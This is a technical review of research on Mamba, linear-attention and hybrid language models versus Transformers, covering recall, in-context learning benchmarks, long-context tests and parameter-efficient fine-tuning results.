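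Sparse parity is a different problem from tracking the parity of a long string, which Mamba cannot do but Mamba-3 can, because its complex-valued state can rotate by half a turn at each 1 in the input.

In the retrieval task, a model sees 32 pairs of random 20-dimensional vectors and must then return the partners of 4 or 16 of the vectors. Mamba's mean squared error was above 0.1 in every setting, while a Transformer of width 128 got below 0.0001 with 16 queries. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to Mamba's limited state. As with copying, lack of space does not fully explain the failure, because the 32 pairs contain only 1,280 numbers and even the narrower Mamba they tested has room for 2,048 in each of its eight blocks.

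MambaFormer learned both sparse parity and retrieval. It starts with a Mamba block, which replaces the positional encoding that normally gives attention each token's position. A hybrid that started with attention also learned parity, but needed far more training.

The hybrids' advantage depended on the task. On RegBench, a model is given strings from an invented formal language and has to continue them with valid symbols. After 15 passes over the training data, the hybrid MambaFormer scored 99.8%, the Transformer 92.6% and Mamba 69.4%. After 120 passes, the Transformer reached 98.9% and Mamba 87.8%. On another artificial language, GINC, MambaFormer came last with 79.6%, behind the Transformer (84.2%) and Mamba (87.1%), although the margins of error overlap. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, scored highest, at 96.4%.

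### How the answer develops inside the model

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) ran similar regression tests on models with 9.5 million parameters in *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* Mamba and the Transformer both matched least squares on prompts of up to 40 examples, the length used in training. On longer prompts, all three Mamba models got substantially worse, while two of the three Transformers changed very little.

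S4, Mamba's predecessor, did much worse than least squares at every length. Grazzi and colleagues suggest that this is because S4 applies the same update to every token. But when Park and colleagues put S4's fixed update inside a Mamba block, most of the gap to Mamba on linear regression disappeared. The surrounding block, with its gating, therefore seems to matter more for this task than varying the update by token.

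Grazzi and colleagues also looked at how predictions form. They passed the internal representation after each layer through the model's output layer, then corrected the result with a scale and shift fitted on ten further examples. This gave them a prediction and an error for every layer.

On linear regression, each layer reduced the error by a roughly constant factor in both architectures, much as each step does in iterative methods such as gradient descent. Both models did better than 24 steps of gradient descent. On decision trees, the error stayed high through more than half of the layers. When the prompt had 160 examples, Mamba's middle layers reached a good solution and its later layers made it worse, so the long prompt had not simply overfilled the memory.

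Many algorithms improve gradually, so the probing does not identify which one Mamba uses. *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* (2025) gives a mathematical account of the simplest case, in which the state holds an estimate of w that improves with each token. *Probing In-Context Learning* (2025) also repeated the regression test and again found Mamba close to least squares, though it learned more slowly early in training.

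### Learning from the prompt or memorising

Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, compared 13 architectures with up to about 500,000 parameters, including recurrent and convolutional networks older than the Transformer. All 13 learned simple versions of linear regression, classification and associative recall (looking up a value by its key). In the hardest regression setting, Mamba, RetNet and both Transformers matched a standard statistical method after 31 examples.

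Lee and colleagues trained the models on prompts of up to 32 examples and tested them on as many as 1,024. Mamba and both Transformers deteriorated badly on prompts far longer than those in training, so this weakness is not specific to recurrent models. RetNet, RWKV and the older recurrent networks held up better, possibly because they rely more on nearby tokens.

In another experiment, the models had to label images of handwritten characters. In some training prompts, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times with its label. A model could read the label from the prompt or memorise the labels of all characters during training. The test used new characters with random labels, so memorising no longer worked.

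When half the training prompts contained such repeats, a Llama-2-style Transformer and Hyena, a model built on long convolutions, showed a strong preference for learning from the prompt. Mamba, RWKV and a GPT-2-style Transformer did so consistently once the share reached 90%. RetNet, which had been among the best on the earlier tasks, learned from the prompt in only 2 of 108 runs. An architecture that can learn from the prompt may still not do so when training allows alternatives, and training on ordinary text allows many.

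Lee and colleagues also trained models of about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories and gave them examples such as a girl who hurts her knee and is sad. When the examples swapped "happy" and "sad", most architectures failed to follow the new rule, except Hyena, which improved steadily up to five examples per class. Success on the synthetic tasks thus did not carry over to a very simple task in words, at least at this size.

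### Associative recall and the size of the state

A model can do regression with a few running totals, but associative recall forces it to keep the individual examples. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced the version that most later work uses, multi-query associative recall (MQAR). The prompt lists keys with their values and then repeats the keys in a different order:

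A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

Earlier versions of the test had a single question and used fewer than about 50 symbols. Attention-free models of the time solved them but still predicted real text less well than Transformers. Arora and colleagues traced most of this gap to tokens that complete a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same text, such as "Rice" when "Tim Rice" appears again. These were 6.4% of tokens and accounted for 82% of the gap on average. A Transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

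On MQAR with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a two-layer Transformer of width 64 solved the task at every sequence length up to 512. The attention-free models RWKV, Hyena and H3 needed a width at least equal to the sequence length. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) showed that accuracy rises with the size of the recurrent state, both within and across architectures. The update rule also matters, since Dao and Gu found that Mamba-2 did significantly better than Mamba even when their states were the same size.

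*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports results for a newer two-layer model that had to recall 256 pairs from sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Numbers in the state | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8,192 | 72.93% |
| 16,384 | 94.97% |
| 32,768 | 98.97% |
| 65,536 | Over 99% |

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) derived that the state size Mamba needs is proportional to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Doubling the number of pairs therefore doubles the required state size, as does squaring the vocabulary size, for example from 8,192 to about 67 million tokens.

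The formula follows from the mechanism that Koren and colleagues identified in trained models. The short convolution joins each key to the value after it, and the state stores the pairs as a lookup table. A larger state reduces the interference between the pairs.

### Failures that came from tuning

Some of the early results understated what recurrent models can do. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, did more than 3,000 training runs on MQAR and copying. Transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates (the size of each training step), while Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range that the four learning rates tried in *Zoology* could miss. With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba solved MQAR at widths far below the sequence length.

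Park and colleagues also tried four learning rates over the same range in their retrieval test, so poor tuning may explain part of Mamba's failure there. In a separate check on linear regression, a better optimizer and learning-rate schedule helped Mamba and MambaFormer considerably more than the Transformer.

The shape of the network also affects copying. At 150 million parameters, a Mamba model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024 copied strings with 16% accuracy. One with 12 layers and a width of 1,408 reached 100%, as did the Transformer. A fixed-size state can still store only a limited amount, but the poor copying that Jelassi and colleagues saw in small Mamba models was probably due in part to the choice of learning rate and shape.

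With only one layer, the usual ranking reverses. Mamba scored 99% on MQAR, while attention scored 2% because it normally needs one layer to link each value to its key and another to look the value up. Adding a short convolution raised one-layer attention to 99%.

DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without decay, tolerated different learning rates as well as the Transformer did. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay makes Mamba hard to train, since it weakens the training signal from distant tokens. Gated DeltaNet, the version used in Olmo Hybrid and Qwen3.5, adds decay back.

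### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) repeated the recall tests with newer layers, including DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. The layers with decay learned more slowly but gradually approached the others. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet needed about 32 numbers in the state for each pair they recalled. With a vocabulary of 32,768 instead of 8,192, linear attention needed about 36 numbers per pair, close to the 37 that Koren and colleagues' formula predicts. The number of parameters made little difference.

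One DeltaNet layer, with a state as large as those in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token prompt. The older conclusion that recurrent models are poor at recall therefore needs correcting, because a single layer can recall thousands of items, although its capacity is limited.

Layers with states of equal size can still perform very differently. When single layers had to copy 4,096 random tokens, DeltaNet got 90.4% right, Gated DeltaNet 88.0% and Kimi Delta Attention only 48.5%. Kimi Delta Attention sets a separate decay for each channel of the state, and many of its channels never learned to retain information.

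Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained language models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of ordinary text. They then had the models predict a repeated passage, giving them the correct earlier tokens at every step. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the Transformer was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than when it had not seen the passage.

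After fine-tuning on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8% at 4,096 tokens. Its state size had not changed, so the state was already large enough before fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on text with nothing to copy from 49.4% to 22.4%.

Lindqvist and Orvieto got better results with a milder approach. For the last 20% of pretraining, they repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave extra weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four recurrent architectures, but general prediction got slightly worse. In their data, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, so ordinary pretraining provides little training signal for recall.

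## Prompting tests on pretrained language models

Small models trained on synthetic tasks cannot show how a full language model responds to a written prompt. Researchers have therefore tested how much pretrained recurrent and hybrid models gain from worked examples and how well they use information in the prompt.

### How much worked examples help

In *Mamba State-Space Models Can Be Strong Downstream Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) compared Mamba and Mamba-2 with Pythia, a family of Transformers from the research group EleutherAI. All three families were trained on the same corpus and come in five similar sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks of common sense and school science, with zero, one, three or five worked examples in the prompt.

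The measure is the average percentage by which examples raise a model's score. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, for instance, Pythia 2.8B answered 32.9% of the questions correctly without examples and 35.0% with five, a relative gain of 6.4%. Across the five benchmarks, its average gain was 1.7% with one example, 2.9% with three and 3.1% with five, or about 2.6% overall. Mamba 2.8B's overall gain, calculated the same way, was 1.4%, which is 56% of Pythia's.

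Across all sizes, Mamba gained 38% as much as Pythia from examples in the prompt, and Mamba-2 gained 82% as much. Halloran and colleagues then instruction-tuned the models with LoRA on 242,000 samples. After tuning, Mamba gained 81.5% as much from examples as the Pythia models tuned the same way, and Mamba-2 gained about 132% as much.

These percentages are ratios of very small numbers, and they vary widely with size. Before instruction tuning, the average gains for Mamba and Pythia were:

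| Size (Mamba / Pythia) | Mamba's gain | Pythia's gain | Mamba's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M / 160M | −0.7% | −0.2% | – |
| 370M / 410M | 0.5% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 790M / 1B | 2.4% | 1.7% | 141% |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 0.5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 1.4% | 2.6% | 56% |

The "38%" therefore reflects average gains of about 0.8% for Mamba and 2% for Pythia, on benchmarks where examples hardly help either model. Examples made every model worse on a sixth benchmark, LAMBADA, which Halloran and colleagues left out of the average.

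Pythia is also a weak baseline. Mamba 2.8B with no examples beat Pythia 2.8B with five examples on all five benchmarks. Measuring improvement as a percentage favours Pythia, because the same gain is a larger percentage of a lower starting score.

The 132% figure for Mamba-2 comes from only five models, and one of them, the 2.7B model, is an outlier. That model also had a smaller LoRA rank than the Mamba and Pythia models of its size (64 instead of 128), because the higher rank did not fit in memory. Instruction tuning probably made Mamba better at using examples, since every Mamba model above 130M improved steadily with more examples after tuning, but the size of the effect is less certain.

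All these figures come from the 2024 preprint. Halloran and colleagues published a journal version in 2025 as *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*. Its abstract omits the percentages, focuses on numerical stability and presents the few-shot study as a supplement to other work.

### Multiple-choice questions at 8 billion parameters

Examples make a larger difference on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four possible answers per question. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare a Transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 model, each with about 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained all three on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same hyperparameters.

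The pure recurrent models matched the Transformer on common-sense and science benchmarks but scored close to chance on MMLU. To find out why, Waleffe and colleagues asked the questions in three formats:

- **Letter:** the prompt shows the question and four answers labelled A to D, and the model's choice is the letter to which it gives the highest probability.
- **Answer text:** the prompt is the same, but the model's choice is the most probable full answer.
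- **Cloze:** the prompt shows only the question, and the model's choice is again the most probable full answer.

The table gives accuracy in percent without examples and with five. Guessing scores 25%.

| Format | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 38.3 → 46.3 | 28.6 → 28.0 | 28.9 → 29.2 |
| Answer text | 33.5 → 46.6 | 27.4 → 29.2 | 28.5 → 30.7 |
| Cloze | 37.3 → 39.2 | 38.3 → 39.3 | 37.7 → 38.2 |

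In the cloze format, all three models did about equally well, so the recurrent models had learned the facts. Showing the recurrent models the possible answers lowered their scores by about ten points. Five examples of the letter format raised the Transformer's score by eight points but did not change Mamba's. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that the recurrent models could not route information about each answer to a single letter, which attention does easily.

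Longer training removed most of this weakness. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7% with five examples, compared with 50.1% for the Transformer. The longer run also used larger batches and a learning rate three times as high. Since Mamba is sensitive to the learning rate on small recall tasks, the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

Waleffe and colleagues trained a hybrid on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. It has 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

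| Model | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 45.7 | 50.1 | 4.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 47.3 | 48.7 | 1.5 |
| Hybrid | 51.5 | 53.6 | 2.1 |

The hybrid had the highest score in both columns but gained only half as much from examples as the Transformer, so its higher final score does not mean that it responds to examples as well. A lack of room to improve does not explain the smaller gain, because none of the models was near the maximum score. However, these are single training runs on one benchmark.

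### Looking up a phone number

Unlike MMLU, which also tests knowledge, the phonebook task introduced by Jelassi and colleagues tests only how well a model uses its prompt. The prompt lists random names and phone numbers, gives two example questions with answers, and then asks for one more number.

The 8-billion-parameter Transformer answered almost perfectly on phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Longer training helped much less here than on MMLU. Even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 failed on phone books longer than about 1,000 tokens.

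The wrong answers usually shared several digits with the correct number, in the right positions. The model had therefore stored some information about each entry, but too imprecisely to reproduce the number. Waleffe and colleagues call this fuzzy memory. It fits the lookup-table account of the recurrent state, in which overlapping entries interfere.

Waleffe and colleagues also gave the name before the phone book, so that the models could pick out the entry to keep as they processed it. This helped Mamba and Mamba-2, but their accuracy still declined at input lengths well below 4,096 tokens. In Jelassi and colleagues' experiments, a small Mamba model trained on a similar task had perfect accuracy when the key came first. The 8B Mamba and Mamba-2 models had not been trained on the phone book task, and Waleffe and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on it would help.

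### Why the order of the prompt matters

A question at the end of a prompt cannot affect what a recurrent model has already stored from the text before it. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) analyses this effect using set disjointness, a standard problem in communication complexity.

A model reads a set A and then a set B, and has to say whether they share an element. For example:

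A = 7, 11, 17, 16, 4, 6, 9

B = 8, 1, 5, 6

Sets A and B share the number 6. A model that reads from left to right has to store all of A, because any element might reappear in B. It can then check each element of B as it arrives. Reading B first would require storing only four numbers instead of seven. In a typical prompt, the document comes first, like A, and the question second, like B, so the usual order is the harder one.

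Arora and colleagues trained small recurrent models to find the element shared by two sets of up to 1,024 numbers. The models did better when the shorter set came first, and the difference tended to be largest for models with small states.

A user can avoid the problem without knowing the best order by giving the whole prompt twice: document, question, document, question. When the model reads the document the second time, its state already contains the question. Arora and colleagues proved that some recurrent models given repeated input can solve set disjointness with memory proportional to the smaller set, whichever set comes first.

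They tested the method on six tasks in which a model answers questions about a supplied text or extracts facts from it. The models below have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order. Based is a recurrent design with a larger state than Mamba's.

| Model | Prompt given once | Prompt given twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 47.8 | 57.8 | 10.0 |
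| Based | 40.3 | 51.8 | 11.5 |
| Mamba | 34.7 | 46.5 | 11.8 |

Repetition helped the recurrent models a great deal, but it helped the Transformer almost as much, so Mamba's deficit against the Transformer shrank only from 13.1 points to 11.3. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't come from compensating for the limits of the recurrent state. A Transformer also processes text from left to right, so it too goes through the first copy of the document before it reaches the question.

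The gains differed more on a task of extracting details from US Food and Drug Administration documents. Mamba improved by 13.8 points and the Transformer by 5.5, although the Transformer had less room to improve because it started at 83.7%.

A recurrent model's compute grows in proportion to prompt length, so doubling the prompt only doubles the compute. In a speed test with prompts of 32,768 tokens, a Based layer took 9 milliseconds to process the doubled prompt, while an optimised attention layer took 108 milliseconds to process the prompt once.

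These tests also show how much the comparison depends on the choice of Transformer. Mamba 2.8B had beaten Pythia 2.8B on Halloran and colleagues' tasks, but on these six it scored five points less than Arora and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer, which follows the more recent Llama design, even though Mamba had been trained on six times as much text. The two sets of tasks differ, so the stronger Transformer explains only part of the reversal.

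### How attention heads find the answer

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage mechanism, called gather-and-aggregate, that trained models use to retrieve information from a prompt. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head condenses each answer option into one representative token. A later aggregate head uses these tokens to retrieve the information most relevant to the question.

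Earlier work had found similar heads in Transformers that answer multiple-choice questions. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* shows that these heads are part of a more general retrieval mechanism, which SSMs also learn without attention. The patterns in SSMs are smoother. An attention head can give almost all its weight to one token, while a recurrent head has to read the same information from a state in which many tokens overlap.

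This may explain why Mamba did poorly on the letter format of MMLU, where the model has to match an answer to its label. It may also explain why a hybrid needs few attention layers. If retrieval depends on a small number of heads that can select precisely, a few attention layers can supply those heads, and the other layers can be recurrent.

### What four attention layers restore

Results from NVIDIA's hybrid support this account. It solved the phonebook task perfectly up to 5,500 tokens, somewhat beyond its training length of 4,096. After further training on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, it solved the task with phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. On 12 standard benchmarks, the hybrid averaged 2.65 points more than the Transformer.

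Waleffe and colleagues also ran RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tests of how well a model uses a long prompt. Several hide a "needle", such as a number, in unrelated text and end with a question about it. The harder versions add similar needles as decoys. In variable tracking, the model must name the variables that end up with a given value after a chain of assignments. The scores below are for prompts of 4,096 tokens, and each needle row is the average of three tests.

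| Test | Mamba-2 | Transformer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle | 93.7 | 91.8 | 98.6 |
| One needle among decoys | 19.8 | 83.8 | 93.7 |
| Variable tracking | 76.5 | 79.2 | 90.6 |
| Keyword extraction | 76.6 | 76.3 | 65.6 |
| Average of all 13 tests | 52.1 | 77.6 | 82.0 |

Pure Mamba-2 could find a single unusual item in 4,096 tokens but could not find a particular item among many similar ones. It should therefore retain a single distinctive instruction more easily than one rule in a long list of similar ones. The hybrid did well on both kinds of test.

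On longer prompts, the hybrid did better at variable tracking for a different reason. The prompt includes a worked example, and the long-context versions of the Transformer tended to copy its answer instead of solving the new problem. They scored 7% at 16,000 tokens and below 1% at 32,000, while the hybrid scored 83% and 80%. This test accounts for almost half of the hybrid's lead in the RULER average at both lengths, so that lead exaggerates its general advantage.

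The hybrid did worse on some questions that require combining facts from several documents. On one version of HotpotQA, which tests this, the hybrid's 16,000-token version scored 42%, compared with 49% for the Transformer. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents interfere with the recurrent state because the question comes only at the end. They also suspect the training data, which joined unrelated texts to make long ones. But on RULER's version of HotpotQA, which uses different filler documents, the hybrid scored 44% and the Transformer 37%. Neither explanation accounts for this reversal by itself.

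The hybrid was also more sensitive to wording. On Musique, another test with several documents, small changes to the prompt moved the hybrid's score between 10.6 and 16.2, and the Transformer's between 15.3 and 17.7. The standard prompts for these tests come from a benchmark suite whose creators optimised them for Transformers, which may explain some of the hybrid's deficit. A developer who switches to a hybrid should therefore retest existing prompts even if the new model has better benchmark scores.

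### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo Hybrid, which has newer recurrent layers, with Olmo 3 over a longer training run of up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. So not all hybrids start slowly on multiple-choice questions as NVIDIA's did, which trailed its Transformer on MMLU until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

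Both Olmo models needed additional training to handle long prompts. For Olmo 3, the developers used YaRN, which rescales the signals that mark each token's position in the attention layers. For the hybrid, Merrill and colleagues tried YaRN and also DroPE, which removes those signals after most of the training is complete. They expected DroPE to suit a hybrid because its recurrent layers already register the order of tokens. The RULER scores were:

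| Model and method | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

At 64K tokens, the hybrid with DroPE leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points, but the lead is 6.0 points when both models use YaRN. The 6.0-point lead is the better estimate of the effect of architecture, because the table has no result for Olmo 3 with DroPE. At 4K, the hybrid is about three points worse, so it does not use prompts better at every length.

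Olmo 3 is an unusual baseline for this purpose because the hybrid replaces only its sliding-window layers, so both models have the same share of layers with full attention. The result shows that Gated DeltaNet layers can be better than sliding-window layers on long prompts, but a Transformer with full attention in every layer might do better than either model.

Merrill and colleagues also trained the hybrid slightly differently after pretraining. They used a filtered version of the data, doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs, as the developers had done for the larger Olmo 3 32B. These changes could account for part of the difference.

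RULER tests whether a model can find information when asked about it. A model has to follow a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation, without being reminded. If the instructions are to answer in French or never to give out a customer's address, the model has to apply them in every later reply, even when the user doesn't mention them. A high RULER score at 64K tokens shows that the model can still access information at that length, but it could fail to act on it.

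### Which words a hybrid predicts better

Benchmark scores combine many abilities. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) separates some of them by comparing Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid one token at a time. The researchers ran both models on the same articles, books, scientific papers and code. At each position, they measured the difference in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that came next.

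The hybrid did better on most kinds of token. Its lead was about 0.04 (a probability about 4% higher) on nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words that carry meaning, and closer to 0.02 on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". It also did better on predictions that depend on following the text, such as which person a pronoun refers to.

The hybrid's lead almost disappeared when the next token completed a phrase that had already occurred in the text. The lead shrank as the repeated phrase got longer. The hybrid also had no advantage on closing brackets, which attention can match to their opening brackets without recurrent layers.

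Ai2 then compared a Transformer, a hybrid and a pure recurrent model, each with 1 billion parameters. On meaningful words that were not repetitions, the hybrid did best, followed by the pure recurrent model and then the Transformer. On repeated tokens, the pure recurrent model did worst.

The copying deficit that Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found in 2023 therefore persists in a newer pure recurrent model, but a hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers largely avoids it. This matters most for prompts whose answers must reproduce names, numbers or passages exactly. For example, a pure recurrent model may get a customer's order number wrong even if it predicts ordinary prose better than a Transformer.

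## Fine-tuning experiments: which parts of the model to train

When a prompt is not enough, developers can train the model further. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and works on any architecture, but it takes a lot of memory and produces a full copy of the model for each task. Methods that need less memory and storage train only a small part of the model or a small addition to it. Most of these methods come from work on Transformers, and some rely on features that recurrent layers lack.

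Prefix tuning adds trained vectors to the cached keys and values of every attention layer, where they act like extra tokens at the start of the prompt. Mamba has no such cache, so the method does not carry over directly. BitFit trains only bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, and most of Mamba's linear layers have none. LoRA carries over more easily, but developers have to choose which matrices to adapt.

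In a pure Mamba model, the candidates for fine-tuning are the linear projections and the SSM module between them. The projections carry each token's vector into and out of the block. The SSM module contains A and the small matrices that compute B, C and Δ from the token. It determines what the layer remembers but holds only about 4% of the weights in the smallest Mamba.

### Why a trained prefix can do no more than an initial state

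Consider one channel of a simple SSM with fixed parameters:

hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

The state normally starts at zero. Suppose that training places M extra inputs p₁, …, p_M in front of the text. Once the layer has read them, its state is

h* = Āᴹ⁻¹B̄p₁ + Āᴹ⁻²B̄p₂ + … + B̄p_M

and after t tokens of text it is

hₜ = Āᵗh* + Āᵗ⁻¹B̄x₁ + … + B̄xₜ

The prefix enters this formula only through h*, so a layer with no prefix that starts from h* gives the same outputs on every text. A trained initial state can therefore do anything a trained prefix can.

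The reverse holds only for sufficiently long prefixes. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models* (Galim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a prefix can produce every initial state only if it has at least as many tokens as the channel's state has numbers. The proof assumes that the decay factors all differ and that B̄ contains no zeros. For example, suppose that the state has two numbers, which shrink by factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per token, and that B̄ adds each input to both. A one-token prefix p leaves the state at (p, p), so it can't produce the state (1, 3). That state requires two tokens, p₁ = 5 and p₂ = −1.5, because 0.5·5 − 1.5 = 1 and 0.9·5 − 1.5 = 3.

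In Mamba, Ā and B̄ change from token to token, but the first half of the argument still holds because the SSM passes only its state to the next token. (The short convolution also passes on a few recent inputs, which the proof leaves out.) The SSM also carries a written prompt forward only in its state, so a developer could save the states that a long system prompt leaves in each layer and load them later instead of processing the prompt again.

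The factor Āᵗ in the formula is a further weakness because it shrinks with each token. In the example, the contribution of (1, 3) falls to about (0.001, 1.05) after ten tokens and almost to zero after a hundred. In an attention layer, trained prefix vectors stay in the cache, so the thousandth token can attend to them as easily as the first token can.

Galim and colleagues compared these methods on a 130-million-parameter Mamba using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning, which trains extra tokens only at the model's input, scored 63.8. Prefix tuning scored 68.6, initial-state tuning 76.8 and LoRA 80.5. The order fits the theory, but one task, MNLI, accounts for about three quarters of the gap between prefix and initial-state tuning. Prefix tuning scored 35.6% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, while initial-state tuning scored 78.5%. The prefix had only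 one token, so a longer or better-trained one might have scored higher.

### LoRA on the projections and inside the SSM

The same paper compares LoRA placements. The table shows GLUE scores for the 130M Mamba and Spider scores for the 1.4B model. In Spider, the model turns an English question into a database query, and the score is the share of queries that return the right result.

| Method | What it trains | GLUE | Spider |
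|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | Extra tokens at the input | 63.8 | 43.6 |
| Prefix tuning | Extra tokens in every layer | 68.6 | 39.7 |
| LoRA | SSM module | 76.9 | 55.0 |
| LoRA | Input projection | 81.2 | 57.5 |
| LoRA | Projections and SSM module | 80.3 | 57.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 80.5 | 66.2 |

In Galim and colleagues' experiments, LoRA was less effective on the SSM module than on the linear projections for a similar number of trained weights, and applying it to both was no better than applying it to the projections alone. They conclude that LoRA is effective on the projections and fails on the SSM module. "Fails" is too strong, because LoRA on the SSM module alone raised the GLUE score from 41.0 without fine-tuning to 76.9.

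The structure of the layer helps explain this. Mamba multiplies a token by the input projection and then by the SSM's own matrices to get B, C and Δ. Changing the input projection therefore changes all three, but it cannot change A. Galim and colleagues proved that, in a simplified Mamba, a change to the projection can reproduce the effect of any change to the matrices for B and C and to one of the two matrices for Δ. The simplified model uses separate projections to compute these parameters and to produce the input to be stored. A real Mamba uses the same projection for both, so the result is only approximate there.

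To train A as well, the team devised sparse dimension tuning. A short warm-up trains the whole SSM module on a small part of the data. Training then continues only in the channels whose decay changed most, while LoRA adapts the projections. With 99% of the channels frozen, this method beat using LoRA on both the SSM module and the projections by 0.3 points on GLUE and 1.0 on Spider. These gains are small, and each is the best of three settings.

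Differences of a few points on Spider are unreliable. The input projection has two halves, one leading to the SSM and one to a gate. LoRA scored 60.8 when applied to the SSM half, 57.5 when applied to both halves, and 46.3 when applied to the gate half, which was lower than any LoRA placement inside the SSM. Full fine-tuning scored well above every LoRA placement at 1.4 billion parameters, but at 2.8 billion, LoRA on all layers came within a point of it (70.9 against 71.8).

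Mamba-2 does not fully fit the rule either. On Spider, LoRA worked best for the 1.3-billion-parameter model when applied to both the projections and the SSM module. The model then scored 64.5, close to the 64.8 it reached with full fine-tuning. It scored at most 57.9 with LoRA on the projections alone and at most 55.5 with LoRA on the SSM module alone.

Results differed again for Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers. The team froze the attention layers and adapted only the Mamba layers, though the attention layers could also use the tokens that prompt tuning adds to the input. On Spider, prompt tuning scored 74.9, BitFit 73.7 and LoRA 69.3. BitFit adds no tokens, so prompt tuning may have beaten LoRA because LoRA did poorly on this task, rather than because attention layers can look up the trained tokens at any distance. When Jamba had to turn structured data into sentences, prompt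 tuning scored only 6.3 for overlap with reference texts, against 37.8 for LoRA.

### A comparison with Transformers

*MambaPEFT* (Yoshimura, Hayashi and Maeda, 2024) tested 20 variants of seven fine-tuning methods. For language, it trained Mamba and Pythia models on 170,000 common-sense questions and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks. Both families were pretrained on the same data, so the comparison is close to matched.

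| Size (Pythia / Mamba) | Pythia, all weights | Pythia, LoRA | Mamba, all weights | Mamba, LoRA on input projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M / 130M | 42.0 | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| 410M / 370M | 46.0 | 45.7 | 48.2 | 47.2 |
| 1B / 790M | 48.3 | 47.1 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 50.5 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 52.6 |

LoRA came within about one point of full fine-tuning in both the Mamba family and the Pythia family of Transformers, though it trained a larger share of the weights in Mamba (1.1–2.2%) than in Pythia (0.4–0.8%).

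Yoshimura and colleagues go further and conclude that such methods are more effective for Mamba than for Transformers. Their clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where these methods beat full fine-tuning by a wider margin on a Mamba-based model than on a Transformer. The language results give less support. The comparison includes only scores after training, so Mamba may already have been ahead. They also tried several methods on Mamba but only LoRA on Pythia, which gave Mamba more chances at a high score.

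The results for two of those methods contradict the ranking that Galim and colleagues found. Affix tuning inserts trained tokens just before the SSM and discards their outputs, which makes it a form of prefix tuning. Additional-scan adds entries to each channel's state and trains only the weights that control them. Each entry in a Mamba state has its own recurrence, so the original entries evolve as before.

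On the 1.4B Mamba, affix tuning scored 53.9 and Additional-scan 53.5, both higher than full fine-tuning and LoRA on the input projection. But in Galim and colleagues' tests, Additional-scan was the worst method on GLUE, with 62.4. Affix tuning's performance also depended on model size, since its basic version came last among the methods on the 130M model.

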